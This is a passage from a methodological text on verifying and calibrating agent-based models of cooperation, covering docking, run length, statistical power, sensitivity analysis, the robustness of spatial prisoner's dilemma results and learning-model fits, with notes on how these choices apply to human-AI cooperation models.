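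The modeller can also test the whole program on a case solved by hand. In the earlier example of one tit-for-tat player among 19 defectors, tit for tat should take over in about 13 per cent of runs at β = 1 and in 5 per cent at β = 0. If the program mistakenly matches each player with itself as well, the lone tit-for-tat player earns 3 points from playing itself and takes over in about 18 per cent of runs at β = 1. A thousand runs are enough to reveal the error. At β = 0, however, payoffs have no effect on copying, so the faulty program would pass.

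### Docking one model with another

A stricter check is for someone else to write a second program from the model's description and compare its results with the original's. In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) extended this check to models built separately for different purposes and called it docking, after the docking of spacecraft. Axelrod had built a model of how culture spreads between neighbouring villages. Epstein and Axtell had a much larger model, Sugarscape, whose agents also move, trade and fight. They altered Sugarscape to match Axelrod's model, using his draft paper and a meeting with him but not his code. The teams then compared how many distinct cultural regions remained at the end of a run.

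The researchers found no statistically significant difference between Axelrod's program and Sugarscape in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the twelfth, on a grid of 20 by 20 villages, Axelrod's program left 16.25 regions on average and Sugarscape left 9.23. The researchers traced this to the order in which agents acted, a difference they had noticed earlier and judged too small to matter. In Sugarscape, every agent acted once before any agent acted again, whereas Axelrod's program picked an agent at random each time. With 400 agents, about 37 per cent don't act at all during 400 random picks, while others act several times. When Sugarscape was changed to pick agents at random too, its average rose to 14.8, and the difference was no longer significant. Cooperation models involve a similar choice, because players can revise their strategies all at once or one at a time.

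Axtell and colleagues describe three levels of agreement between two programs' results. Numerical identity means both programs give the same numbers, which is too much to expect when chance plays a part. Distributional equivalence means statistical tests cannot tell the two sets of results apart. Relational equivalence requires only that both programs show the same pattern, such as cooperation rising with δ.

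Distributional equivalence is easier to claim with fewer runs. Two programs with true success rates of 60 and 80 per cent would usually pass a test based on ten runs each. A suggested improvement is to test whether the difference is smaller than a stated limit. If both programs succeed 80 per cent of the time, it takes about 1,100 runs of each to have a good chance of showing that they differ by less than 5 percentage points.

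The work took Axelrod and Axtell about 60 hours in total, excluding the writing. Wilensky and Rand (2007), in *Making Models Match*, observed that nobody but the original developer had ever replicated most agent-based models, apart from a few classics.

### What to record and how long to run

The modeller has to record the random seed, the starting strategies, the parameter values and the version of the program so that others can repeat a run exactly. The modeller should also save the cooperation rate over time, because the final rate alone doesn't show whether the population had settled.

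The early part of a run reflects the starting strategies as well as the rules, so modellers who want the long-run result usually discard it. But they must keep it if they are studying whether cooperation can get started, because the early part is then the result. To decide how much to discard, they can start some runs with nearly everyone cooperating and others with nearly everyone defecting, then wait until the two sets look alike. If the sets never do, either the outcome depends on the starting strategies or the runs are too short, and the modeller should report the two sets separately.

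A run can also look settled long before it is. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) re-implemented a 1986 model by Axelrod in which 20 players can punish defectors and anyone who sees a defection but fails to punish it. Axelrod had run it five times for 100 generations each, and cooperation became established every time. Galan and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for a million generations each. Cooperation was almost always established after 100 generations, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

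They had a mathematical reason to expect that the early result might not last. Each player has 64 possible strategies, so the population has 64²⁰ possible states, and mutation can eventually turn any of them into any other. Over a long enough run, the share of time the population spends in each state therefore doesn't depend on where it started. A hundred generations were too few to show this, and repeating the 100-generation run 1,000 times would only have made Axelrod's conclusion look more certain.

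The right length for a run depends on how much real time a generation represents. If a generation is one week, 100 generations last about two years and a million last about 19,000 years, so the early result may be more relevant to a policy decision. Galan and Izquierdo acknowledge the objection that societies change too quickly for long-run results to apply. They reply that a generation has no set length in real time in models like this one, which makes it hard to tell the short run from the long run.

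### When the average describes no run

If half the runs end with everyone cooperating and half with everyone defecting, average cooperation is 50 per cent and the average payoff is 2 points a round, but no run ends near either figure. Average cooperation is also 50 per cent in a population where an expected fine of 1.5 points keeps half the players cooperating in every run. A larger fine would help this second population, while the first may need only a few more cooperators at the start.

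A histogram with one entry per run shows the difference, because the first case has two peaks and the second has one. If there is no room for a histogram, the modeller can report the shares of runs that end above 90 per cent cooperation and below 10 per cent.

Even a histogram doesn't show whether each run stays at the same level of cooperation. In Izquierdo and colleagues' partner-leaving model, for example, some runs switched between high and low cooperation. A histogram of one moment could then show two peaks although every run spends time in both states. The modeller should also report how long each state lasts, because a permanent collapse is very different from a temporary one for the people living through it.

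### How many runs are enough

Rounds or generations within a run are not independent observations, because they share the same history. For example, each of ten runs of 1,000 generations might soon settle into full cooperation or full defection with equal probability. A modeller who treated the 10,000 generations as independent would report a standard error (the typical size of the random error in an estimate) of 0.5 percentage points for the cooperation rate. The unit of analysis should be the run, which gives only ten observations and a standard error of 16 points.

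If a share p of n runs succeed, the standard error is

√(p(1−p)/n).

If 80 of 100 runs succeed, the standard error of the success rate is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The true rate probably lies within two standard errors of the result, between about 72 and 88 per cent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

Comparing two designs takes more runs than estimating one rate. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists. To detect a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level, each design needs about

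n = 7.85 × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)]/(p₁−p₂)²

runs. For a stricter standard of 95 per cent power at the 1 per cent level, 17.8 replaces 7.85.

| Success rates to tell apart | Runs per design, 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level | Runs per design, 95 per cent power at the 1 per cent level |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 80 per cent | 80 | 180 |
| 80 and 85 per cent | 900 | 2,050 |
| 80 and 81 per cent | 25,000 | 56,000 |

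With only 100 runs per design, a test would detect the difference between 80 and 85 per cent about 15 per cent of the time, so a modeller who found no significant difference would have learned little about whether the institution works.

*Controlling for false negatives in agent-based models* (Secchi and Seri, 2016) recommends the stricter standard because modellers control everything in their artificial world and can often do more runs. Secchi and Seri reviewed 75 models in 69 articles from 2010 to 2013. By their calculations, 42 models had too few runs, 10 had more than necessary and 4 had about the right number. The articles gave too little information to judge the other 19. Only one article used a power calculation to choose the number of runs. Secchi and Seri's results depend heavily on the effect sizes they had to assume. At the 1 per cent significance level, average power was 42 per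 cent for small effects and 78 per cent for medium ones.

Starting both designs from the same random seeds can reduce the number of runs needed. If the paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, about 450 runs of each design are enough to tell 80 from 85 per cent, instead of 900. This benefit disappears if the designs use their random numbers differently. For example, if an inspection in one design draws an extra number, every later draw can change, leaving the two runs with little in common.

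With enough runs, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, so the modeller should also report its size. More runs reduce random error but don't correct errors in the program. A million runs of the program that matches players with themselves would give a very precise estimate of 18 per cent, when the correct answer is 13 per cent.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when a model's assumptions and parameters change. *Sensitivity analysis* (2016) describes four common goals: finding out whether a result is robust, which elements affect it most, how those elements interact, and in which direction each one changes the result.

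The simplest method changes one parameter at a time and keeps the rest at their baseline values. It takes little computation and its results are easy to interpret, but it can miss effects that depend on a combination of parameters. Suppose a fine produces cooperation only if the authority can detect defection and the players own something the authority can take. If neither condition holds at the baseline, adding just one has no effect, and the modeller may conclude that neither matters. If both hold at the baseline, removing either one ends cooperation, so each can seem to determine the outcome by itself.

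Running all four combinations avoids this problem. This is a factorial design, which tests every combination of the values chosen for each element. *Sensitivity analysis* recommends factorial designs for the first three of its goals.

### Dividing up the variance

Sobol indices express the importance of each parameter as a share of the variation in the outcome. Let Y be 1 if a run ends in cooperation and 0 if it doesn't. The index for a parameter X is the variance of the conditional mean divided by the total variance:

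S = Var(E[Y | X])/Var(Y).

In the example, suppose each condition holds in half of all runs, independently of the other. Both then hold in a quarter of runs, so Y has a mean of 1/4 and a variance of 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. Half the runs end in cooperation when the authority can detect defection, and none do when it can't. These two conditional means, 1/2 and 0, are equally likely and have a variance of 1/16. The index for detection is therefore (1/16)/(3/16) = 1/3. The index for ability to pay is also 1/3, and the interaction between the two conditions accounts for the remaining third of the variance. A second measure, the total index, adds a parameter's interactions to its own effect and gives 2/3 for each condition.

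The shares depend on how often the modeller assumes each condition holds.

| Chance that each condition holds | Detection alone | Ability to pay alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 9 per cent | 9 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 33 per cent | 33 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 47 per cent | 47 per cent | 5 per cent |

All three rows use the same game rules, so a claim that one parameter explains most of the variance means little without the range the modeller used for each parameter.

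Chance also contributes to the variance. If cooperation follows in only 80 per cent of the runs where both conditions hold, then detection, ability to pay, their interaction and the random seed each account for a quarter of the variance. Averaging many runs for each setting before calculating the indices removes most of the seed's share. A modeller who does this should report it, because the parameters will then appear to explain almost all of the variance.

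### Choosing a method

A full grid of six parameters with ten values each has a million settings. Other methods sample far fewer, and the numbers below are typical choices. Each setting still needs enough runs to average out random variation.

| Method | Settings for six parameters | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, ten values each | 55 | How the result changes with each parameter near one baseline |
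| Morris screening, 20 starting points | 140 | Which parameters matter, and whether their effects vary |
| Latin hypercube sampling | 200 | Results spread across the whole range of every parameter |
| Sobol indices, 1,000 base samples | 8,000 | Each parameter's share of the variance, with and without interactions |

Latin hypercube sampling with 200 settings divides each parameter's range into 200 equal slices, draws one value from each slice and combines the values at random. The settings therefore cover every part of each range. After running the simulation at these settings, the modeller has to fit a statistical model to the results to find out which parameters matter.

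Morris screening also changes one parameter at a time, but from many random starting points. It divides each change in the outcome by the size of the step that produced it. If the average of these ratios, ignoring signs, is large, the parameter matters. If the ratios vary widely, the parameter's effect depends on its own value or on other parameters. In the example with two conditions, adding detection raises cooperation from 0 to 1 if players can pay and does nothing if they can't. The average effect and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so screening detects the effect that a single baseline can miss, though it doesn't show which other parameter the effect depends on.

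ten Broeke, van Voorn and Ligtenberg (2016), in *Which Sensitivity Analysis Method Should I Use for My Agent-Based Model?*, compared three methods on a model of agents harvesting a renewable resource. Each gave useful information, but none gave a complete picture. They recommend starting with an extended version of the one-at-a-time method because it helps to uncover the patterns a model produces and the mechanisms behind them. If cooperation jumps when δ passes 0.5, for example, a graph of the result against δ shows the jump, while a Sobol index reduces it to one number. A method that can detect interactions should then follow. *‘One size does not fit all’ (2020)* argues that the choice should also depend on the purpose of the model. A modeller exploring an abstract mechanism may mainly want to find such jumps, while one advising on a particular fine needs to know which uncertain parameter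 could reverse the advice.

### A published robustness check

*To Be a Truster or Not to Be* (Lim and Masuda, 2024) is a typical example. In its model, players on a network alternate between investing and handling other people's investments, and copy neighbours who earn more. The paper compares a regular grid with a network that has a few highly connected members, and tests whether the results are robust by changing five settings, one at a time.

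| Setting | Baseline | Changed to |
|---|---|---|
| Starting share of players who invest and are trustworthy | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Selection strength β | 10 | 0.1 |
| Mutation rate | 0 | 0.01 |
| Number of players | 1,024 | 256 |
| Average number of neighbours | 4 | 12 |

Lim and Masuda report that the outcomes stayed qualitatively similar and that the main differences between the two networks remained. They describe the changes as order-of-magnitude changes. This is true of β, which fell by a factor of 100, but in this comparison the number of players changed only by a factor of four and the number of neighbours by a factor of three.

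The result for each combination of two payoff parameters is an average over the last 256 generations of 50 simulations, each 5,000 generations long. In the baseline simulations, players only copy one another and no new strategies appear, so a population can become uniform and stay that way. An average share of 50 per cent for a strategy could therefore mean that half the players used it in every run, or that everyone used it in half the runs. Publishing the 50 separate results would let readers distinguish between these cases.

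The check also cannot show how the settings interact. Five settings with two values each have 32 combinations, and this comparison covers six. Testing all 32 at one pair of payoff parameters, with 50 runs each, would take 1,600 runs per network. The baseline took 5,000 runs per network for each division of roles between investors and trustees, because it covered 100 pairs of payoff parameters.

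## Which modelling choices change the conclusion

Lim and Masuda's main result held under all five of their changes of setting, but in several other models of cooperation, changing one technical detail reversed a well-known result or confined it to a few special cases. In a model of people and AI, each of these details is also an assumption about how the two sides behave, even if the modeller chose it only for convenience.

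### Moving together or one at a time

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May placed players on a square grid. Each player either cooperated or defected, had no memory of earlier rounds, and played each neighbour once. All players then simultaneously switched to the strategy of the highest scorer nearby. A player scored 1 for mutual cooperation, T for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 or very close to it otherwise. If every player meets every other, they all end up defecting, but on the grid, cooperators formed clusters and survived. For some values of T, the share of cooperators settled at the same level whatever the starting pattern.

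A year later, Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, repeated the experiment on a grid of 99 by 99 players with a single defector at the centre. When all players updated together, the program reproduced Nowak and May's symmetrical pattern, with cooperators still present after 217 generations. When players updated one at a time in random order, everyone was defecting within about 100 generations. The same happened from any starting pattern that contained at least one defector. Huberman and Glance argued that people in real societies seldom all act at once, so the grid result might come from the program's simultaneous updating rather than from how neighbours interact.

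A small calculation shows how timing can have this effect. Suppose T is 1.9 and each player also plays itself, as in Huberman and Glance's version. Along a straight border between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors, each cooperator scores 6 and each defector opposite scores 3 × 1.9 = 5.7. If everyone updates together, the whole front row of defectors switches and the cooperators gain a row. If only one defector switches, the defectors on either side of it now have four cooperating neighbours and score 7.6, while no cooperator next to it scores more than 7. The player that switched will probably switch back at its next turn. Under either timing, defectors advance from the corners of a block, because a defector there has five cooperating neighbours and scores 9.5, more than any cooperator can.

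Huberman and Glance also let players update one at a time using old scores. The longer the delay, the more cooperation survived. So a model in which people react to last year's news about AI systems could give a different answer from one in which they react at once, even if no two people act at the same time.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, tested how general Huberman and Glance's reversal is by running a wide range of games under both synchronous and asynchronous updating. Timing made little difference when players compared themselves with a randomly chosen neighbour and copied it with a probability proportional to how much more it had earned. Some differences appeared with a rule based on the Moran process. Under Nowak and May's rule of copying the best neighbour, with payoffs set to 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual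 defection, the only important differences were in games with T above about 1.67 and S between 0 and about 0.3. Huberman and Glance used a game in this range, so the effect they found is real but limited to a narrow set of games.

The effect of update timing may be larger on less regular networks. *Coevolution of strategies and update rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Cardillo, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2010) cites an earlier study in which timing made a large difference on networks where a few players have very many connections and everyone copies their best-scoring neighbour. An AI service with millions of users would be one of these highly connected players. The service may also change all its copies overnight, while its users change their habits one by one, so a hybrid model may need both simultaneous and one-by-one updates.

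### Whom players copy and who their neighbours are

Roca and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether Nowak and May's cooperators survived because of the grid or because of the copying rule. They simulated 10,000 players in 1,681 games, with 100 runs for each game. The games included prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and snowdrift games. In a snowdrift game, a player does best by doing the opposite of the other player, as when two drivers are stuck behind the same snowdrift and only one needs to dig. The table compares a grid on which everyone has eight neighbours with a population in which everyone meets everyone.

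| Game | Copy the best neighbour | Copy a random neighbour in proportion to its lead |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | More cooperation in part of the range | Almost no effect |
| Stag hunt | Almost full cooperation | Much more cooperation |
| Snowdrift | More cooperation | Less cooperation |

The snowdrift row explains why two earlier studies disagreed. In 1996, Killingback and Doebeli had players copy the best neighbour and reported that a grid helps cooperation in this game. Hauert and Doebeli later used the proportional rule and reported that a grid often hinders cooperation.

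In the prisoner's dilemma, the grid helped noticeably only under the rule that Nowak and May happened to choose, and even then only for some payoffs. Roca and colleagues show that the scores along a straight border largely decide the outcome under that rule. With eight neighbours and no game against oneself, cooperators advance if

5R + 3S > 3T + 5P.

In the example game, the left side is 15 and the right side is 20, so cooperators cannot advance unless T falls from 5 to below 3.33.

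The stag hunt result depended far less on the rule, and it matters more for repeated games because the choice between grim trigger and always defecting is a stag hunt when δ is high enough. In one of Roca and colleagues' stag hunts, cooperators need more than 65 per cent of a fully mixed population to spread, but on the eight-neighbour grid they took over from a starting share of 50 per cent, even under the proportional rule.

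The result depended on whether a player's neighbours were also each other's neighbours. On the eight-neighbour grid, 43 per cent of pairs of a player's neighbours are, so a player who joins a cooperative cluster already has several cooperators around it. On a four-neighbour grid no such pairs are neighbours, and that grid affected cooperation little more than a random network with the same number of links. The eight-neighbour grid is the closer model if a company's AI agents deal with one another's clients as well as their own. The four-neighbour grid may be closer if each client deals only with its own agent.

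Selection strength, β, also changes the result. When Roca and colleagues lowered β from 10 to 0.1, outcomes on the grid came much closer to those of a mixed population. In the model by Booker and colleagues, a similar change in β reversed the ranking of samaritan and discriminatory AIs.

An earlier comparison by Hauert concluded that the benefit of a grid was almost independent of the update rule. Roca and colleagues attribute their disagreement with him partly to his short runs. He simulated 48 time steps on a grid of 51 by 51 players, and they found that well over 1,000 steps were necessary. They conclude that "it does not seem plausible to expect general laws", and that a modeller should represent the game, update rule and network of the specific problem. *Evolutionary game theory*, a later review by Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), mainly concludes that results across the whole field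 lack generality.

That advice is hard to follow when nobody knows which copying rule people or AI developers use. Cardillo and colleagues made the rules compete by having players who copy a neighbour's strategy also adopt that neighbour's copying rule. On networks of 5,000 players, the proportional rule always displaced a rule based on the Moran process. When the Moran rule competed with copying the best neighbour, the outcome depended on the network and the payoffs. On random networks, those two rules coexisted, with cooperators using one and defectors the other. Competition can therefore rule out some candidates, but it does not pick one rule for every setting. Cardillo and colleagues also note that two recent experiments with people on networks had matched none of the available models.

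### A norm that fades when nobody breaks it

Axelrod's norms model looked stable after 100 generations but usually collapsed when run for a million, and its results depend on much more than run length. Each player's boldness determines how much risk of being seen it will accept when it defects. Its vengefulness is its chance of punishing defectors and players who fail to punish them. Defecting earns a player 3 points and takes 1 point from everyone else. Each punishment takes 2 points from the punisher and 9 from the target.

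Galan and Izquierdo traced the norm's collapse to random drift in vengefulness, which has no effect on anyone's payoff once almost nobody defects. If vengefulness is low when someone does defect, few players punish, and boldness spreads. They then tested several changes to the model, running each changed version 1,000 times for up to 200,000 generations.

| Change to Axelrod's model | Effect on the norm |
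|---|---|
| Mutation rate cut from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent | Collapses much sooner and seldom recovers |
| Cost and size of the penalty for failing to punish cut to a tenth | Collapses quickly |
| New players copy the better of two players drawn at random | Collapses quickly |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | Survives in almost all runs |

The last result follows from the same mechanism, though it looks like a mistake. A bigger temptation produces more defections, so players who neglect to punish get caught more often, and vengefulness stays high. Frequent mutation has a similar effect. At Axelrod's rate, the population has about 1.2 mutations per generation, which leaves little time for drift between defections. A mutation occurs about once in eight generations if the rate is a tenth of that.

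The second row raises the question of which penalties are realistic. In one round, a player can gain 3 points by defecting and lose up to 171 in punishments for it, but can lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Galan and Izquierdo think smaller penalties for failing to punish are more realistic, since people who complain to a latecomer rarely complain as much to colleagues who kept quiet. *Axelrod's metanorms models* points out that without mutation, the starting conditions would matter forever.

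### Which strategies can appear

The norms model allows only 64 strategies. García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, set no limit on strategies and ask whether any form of cooperation is safe from newcomers. They find that when future rounds matter enough, no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable, because none beats every rare newcomer. Many strategies are neutrally stable, which means that no newcomer does better against them, but some newcomers do equally well and can spread by chance.

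García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, conclude that a simulated population can leave any equilibrium. A harmless new strategy can spread by chance until another strategy, which could not have invaded before, is able to. In the earlier example, defectors can invade a tit for tat population once unconditional cooperators exceed 44 per cent.

A population of defectors can also return to cooperation. Suppose everyone always defects in the example game at δ = 0.9. A suspicious version of tit for tat, which defects first and then copies its partner, earns the same 10 points as everyone else, so it can spread by chance. A player who cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner earns 8.1 against a defector but 27 against a suspicious player, because the two cooperate from the second round on. This player therefore does better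 than the existing population once suspicious players exceed about 10 per cent of it.

García and van Veelen checked the argument with populations of 512 and 1,024 players. Each strategy was a machine that could have any number of internal states, with rules for switching between them and a move assigned to each. The populations went back and forth between cooperation and defection.

If a model allows only grim trigger and always defect, cooperation in a large population stays in place once it is established, because without unconditional cooperators no harmless strategy can spread. The choice of permitted strategies can therefore determine whether cooperation can collapse. Greater intelligence does not remove the problem, because the argument holds for strategies of any complexity. García and van Veelen conclude that the level of cooperation depends less on how sophisticated the players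 are than on which new strategies appear and how often. In their example, returning to cooperation takes less drift than leaving it, but it also requires two particular new strategies to appear in the right order.

### Large populations and frequent newcomers

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, August 2026) reports a much more hopeful result. It simulates players whose strategies depend on the last round or the last two. In each generation, most players compare their payoff with that of another player chosen at random, and copy that player's strategy with a probability set by the pairwise formula. The others, 1 per cent in the main simulations, adopt a new strategy at random. With 1,000 players, populations reached the highest possible average payoff in all the prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts tested. With 100 players, many populations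 did not reach it.

Population size can change how much cooperation a model predicts. In the donation game, a form of prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up c and the partner gains 1. When c is about 0.95, players who both cooperate each gain only about 0.05 a round. The median cooperation rate for players who remember the previous two rounds was 54 per cent in populations of 100, 97 per cent in populations of 1,000 and 99 per cent in populations of 10,000.

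Nowak's explanation is that cooperation usually ends through the same drift that undermines tit for tat, in which reciprocators become too lenient. Frequent mutation slows this drift in a large population by maintaining a mixture of different reciprocators, but only disturbs cooperation in a small one. Mutation also shortens periods of defection, because the strategies that can end them appear sooner. With 1,000 players, one round of memory and β set to 10, periods of defection lasted about 80,000 generations when mutation was rare and a few hundred when 0.5% of players mutated in each generation.

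This is consistent with García and van Veelen's theorem. Nowak agrees that cooperation is never fully stable and measures how much of the time it prevails. If cooperative periods last 50,000 generations and periods of defection last 500, the population cooperates 99 per cent of the time, even though every cooperative period ends.

García and van Veelen's simulation results are compatible with Nowak's, although they seem to disagree. García and van Veelen saw cycles with 1,024 players, about the size at which Nowak's populations succeed. But their mutation rate was 0.01 per cent, a hundredth of Nowak's main rate, and their mutants were small alterations of existing strategies. Their matches lasted four rounds on average, whereas his go on for ever. In Nowak's model of the donation game, a population of 1,000 with strong selection also spends more time defecting than cooperating when mutation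 is rarer than 0.01 per cent. Nobody has changed one program into the other step by step to find out which difference matters most.

Nowak's results conflict with the broader claim that reciprocity evolves only when cooperators give up little compared with the benefit they provide. Many of the studies behind that claim used about 100 players and rare mutation. Nowak also finds little cooperation under those conditions, so the older results hold for small populations but do not extend to large ones.

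His own result has conditions as well:

- New strategies have to be extreme. In the main simulations, two-thirds of a newcomer's probabilities of cooperating are close to 0 or 1. When Nowak drew them evenly from the whole range, many games stayed at low payoffs.
- Players must rarely make mistakes. The usual error rate was 1 move in 10,000, and some games did worse when it approached 1 in 100.
- Relationships have to be long. The check with matches of limited length used an average of 1,000 rounds, so it says little about δ = 0.9.
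- Selection must be strong but not extreme, because players who almost always copy whoever earns more can trap the population in defection.

In the prisoner's dilemma, remembering one round was enough for cooperation if players could respond with intermediate probabilities. When every response had to be nearly certain, one round of memory usually failed but two rounds succeeded. Two rounds also helped in snowdrift games where taking turns gives the highest payoff, because players who remembered only one round often settled into fixed roles with lower payoffs.

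The timing of players' updates hardly mattered. Nowak, whose grid model Huberman and Glance had criticised, also ran a version in which players update one at a time. With 1,000 players and two rounds of memory, almost all games again reached the maximum.

The hardest question for human-AI models is what counts as a large population. If most of the AI players are copies of one language model, the diversity that protects cooperation in Nowak's model would be missing. Mutation also has to be reinterpreted for AI players. A new release might behave very differently from the old one, like the newcomers in Nowak's model, or differ in only a few details, like those in García and van Veelen's. According to Nowak's review of earlier work, two studies found less cooperation when new strategies had to resemble existing ones.

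### The choices compared

This literature has no common ranking of these choices. Roca and colleagues come closest to providing one. They found that the type of game and the copying rule mattered far more than timing, but they did not vary memory, and their players could not invent strategies. The other studies measured different outcomes in different models, so the effects they report cannot be compared on one scale. Sobol indices could rank the choices within a single model, but only for the ranges tested.

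The table separates choices that simulations or proofs have shown to matter from those supported so far only by a worked example or a plausible argument. Earlier sections showed that conclusions can also depend on who may punish, what players know about new partners and which payoff baseline the modeller uses.

| Choice | Result it changed or could change | Strength of the evidence | Human-AI assumption |
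|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of updates | Cooperators on Nowak and May's grid survived or died out | Shown, but mainly for one copying rule and a few games | Whether AI copies change all at once and people one by one |
| Copying rule | A grid helped or did nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, and helped or harmed in snowdrift games | Shown in 1,681 games with 100 runs each | Whether users and developers copy the best system or any better one they notice |
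| Network | Cooperation spread in stag hunts where a mixed population would defect | Shown under several copying rules | Whether people who deal with the same AI also deal with one another |
| Selection strength | The grid's effect shrank, and the ranking of two kinds of helpful AI reversed | Shown in two separate models | How strongly results influence what people adopt |
| Run length | Axelrod's norm held for 100 generations and usually collapsed later | Shown in 1,000 runs of one model | How many AI generations pass before the rules change |
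| Penalty for failing to punish | The same norm survived for a time or collapsed quickly | Shown in 1,000 runs of one model | What a monitor loses by ignoring a violation |
| Permitted strategies | Established cooperation became able to collapse | Shown by proof and simulation | Whether an AI can find strategies that nobody programmed |
| Mutation | Frequent newcomers protected the norm, and protected reciprocity in large populations | Shown in two different models | How often new AI behaviour appears, and how new it is |
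| Population size | Cooperation rose from 54 to 97 per cent in a hard donation game | Shown in one author's broad set of simulations | How many AI systems vary independently |
| Memory | Players with nearly certain responses failed with one round and succeeded with two | Shown in the same set of simulations | How much of the past each side can use |
| Relative speed of adaptation | Faster AI adaptation could turn cooperation into defection | Suspected from a worked example with two equations | How much faster AI systems change than people do |
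| Shared updates and faults | Many relationships could fail at the same moment | Suspected from an argument without a simulation | How many AI players are copies of one system |
| Starting mix of language models | Adaptation could lower CoopEval's cooperation scores instead of raising them | Suspected from a calculation with two strategies | Which AI systems are common at the start |

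## Comparing the model with how people treat AI

Experiments can test the assumptions in the table above that are about people. Modellers first use experimental data to calibrate the model, choosing parameters so that it reproduces observed behaviour. They then validate the model on data they did not use for calibration.

A modeller first picks experiments that resemble the situation in the model, then estimates which strategies the participants used or fits a rule for how they learned. The modeller then simulates the same experiments, compares the simulated cooperation rates with the real ones, and finally tries to predict the results of experiments not used for fitting. Most of the available data come from people playing each other, so the methods below start with those data.

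### Estimating which strategies people use

Experiments record moves, and the same moves can come from different strategies. The strategy frequency estimation method starts from a list of candidate strategies. It assumes that each person follows one of them but makes the wrong move with probability γ. If a strategy correctly predicts m of a person's n moves, the likelihood of those moves under that strategy is

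(1−γ)^m × γ^(n−m).

Suppose a partner plays C, D, C, C, C and the person plays C, C, D, C, C. With γ = 0.1, the likelihoods are these:

| Strategy | Moves it predicts | Correct predictions | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | C, C, D, C, C | 5 | 0.59 |
| Always cooperate | C, C, C, C, C | 4 | 0.066 |
| Grim trigger | C, C, D, D, D | 3 | 0.007 |
| Always defect | D, D, D, D, D | 1 | 0.0001 |

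If all four strategies are equally common, there is an 89 per cent chance that this person is playing tit for tat. In a real study, the share of people using each strategy is unknown, so a computer searches for the shares and the value of γ that make everyone's moves most likely.

Tit for tat, grim trigger and always cooperate would all have predicted every move correctly if neither player had ever defected. The method therefore works worst where cooperation is highest, because strategies differ mainly in how they respond to defection.

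The strategies a study identifies also depend on its list of candidate strategies. Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022) used no such list in *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments*. They had 188 people play 100 rounds, either with one partner throughout or with a new one each round. They grouped participants by what had happened to them and how they had responded, then fitted a statistical model to each group. Among people with a fixed partner, they found behaviour resembling always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift. They also concluded that experiments shorter than 25 rounds mostly capture people who are still learning the game, so a strategy estimated from a short experiment may not last.

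### Fitting a learning rule

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, model the learning itself. Their data cover 2,612 people in 161 laboratory sessions, all playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas with other people. Participants cooperated 97 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, 5 per cent after mutual defection and about a third of the time after one player had defected alone. These responses hardly varied between games or over time. The model therefore keeps them fixed and lets only the opening move of each match change. A player opens with cooperation with probability

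1/(1 + exp(−(a + bΔ + e))).

Here Δ is δ minus the threshold above which grim trigger beats always defect against an even mix of the two. That threshold is 0.6 in the example game. The experience term e starts at zero. After each match, it rises by λV if the player opened with cooperation and falls by λV if they opened with defection. V is the player's total payoff from the match, scaled so that a round of mutual cooperation is worth 1 and a round of mutual defection is worth 0.

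The fitted values are a = −0.268, b = 1.291 and λ = 0.182. In the example game at δ = 0.9, they give a 53 per cent chance of cooperating in the opening round of the first match. The chance for the second match depends on how the first one went:

| First match, lasting ten rounds | V | Chance of opening the second match with cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Both players always cooperate | 10 | 87 per cent |
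| The player cooperates with a defector once, then both defect | −0.5 | 51 per cent |
| The player defects on a cooperator once, then both defect | 2 | 44 per cent |

No formula gives the cooperation rates that this rule produces in a whole session, so Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated them. For each set of parameters, simulated players went through matches of the same lengths as in the real session and learned only from each other. They then searched for the parameters whose simulated round-by-round cooperation rates came closest to the real ones. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder also ran the procedure on artificial data to check that it works on a data set of this size.

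The method of simulated moments is similar, but it compares only a few summary figures, called moments, such as the cooperation rate in the first round and the rate after a defection. It usually gives more weight to figures estimated precisely from the data.

In approximate Bayesian computation, the modeller draws parameter values at random from a plausible range, runs the simulation with each draw and keeps the draws whose results come close enough to the data. If the kept draws include very different values, the modeller cannot tell from the data which are right, a problem that finding only the single best fit would not reveal.

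### Predicting data kept out of the fitting

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tested their model in three ways. They divided the sessions into ten groups and predicted each group from the other nine. They then predicted kinds of game the model had not seen. For example, they fitted it only to games in which cooperation can be an equilibrium and predicted games in which it cannot. Finally, they fitted the model to the first halves of some sessions and predicted the second halves of others. The table converts their results into the typical error in a session's cooperation rate, in percentage points.

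| Method | New sessions | New kinds of game | Later halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the same rate for every session | 23 | 30 | 26 |
| Linear regression on Δ | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| Best machine-learning method | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| Learning model with six parameters | 12 | 13 | 15 |

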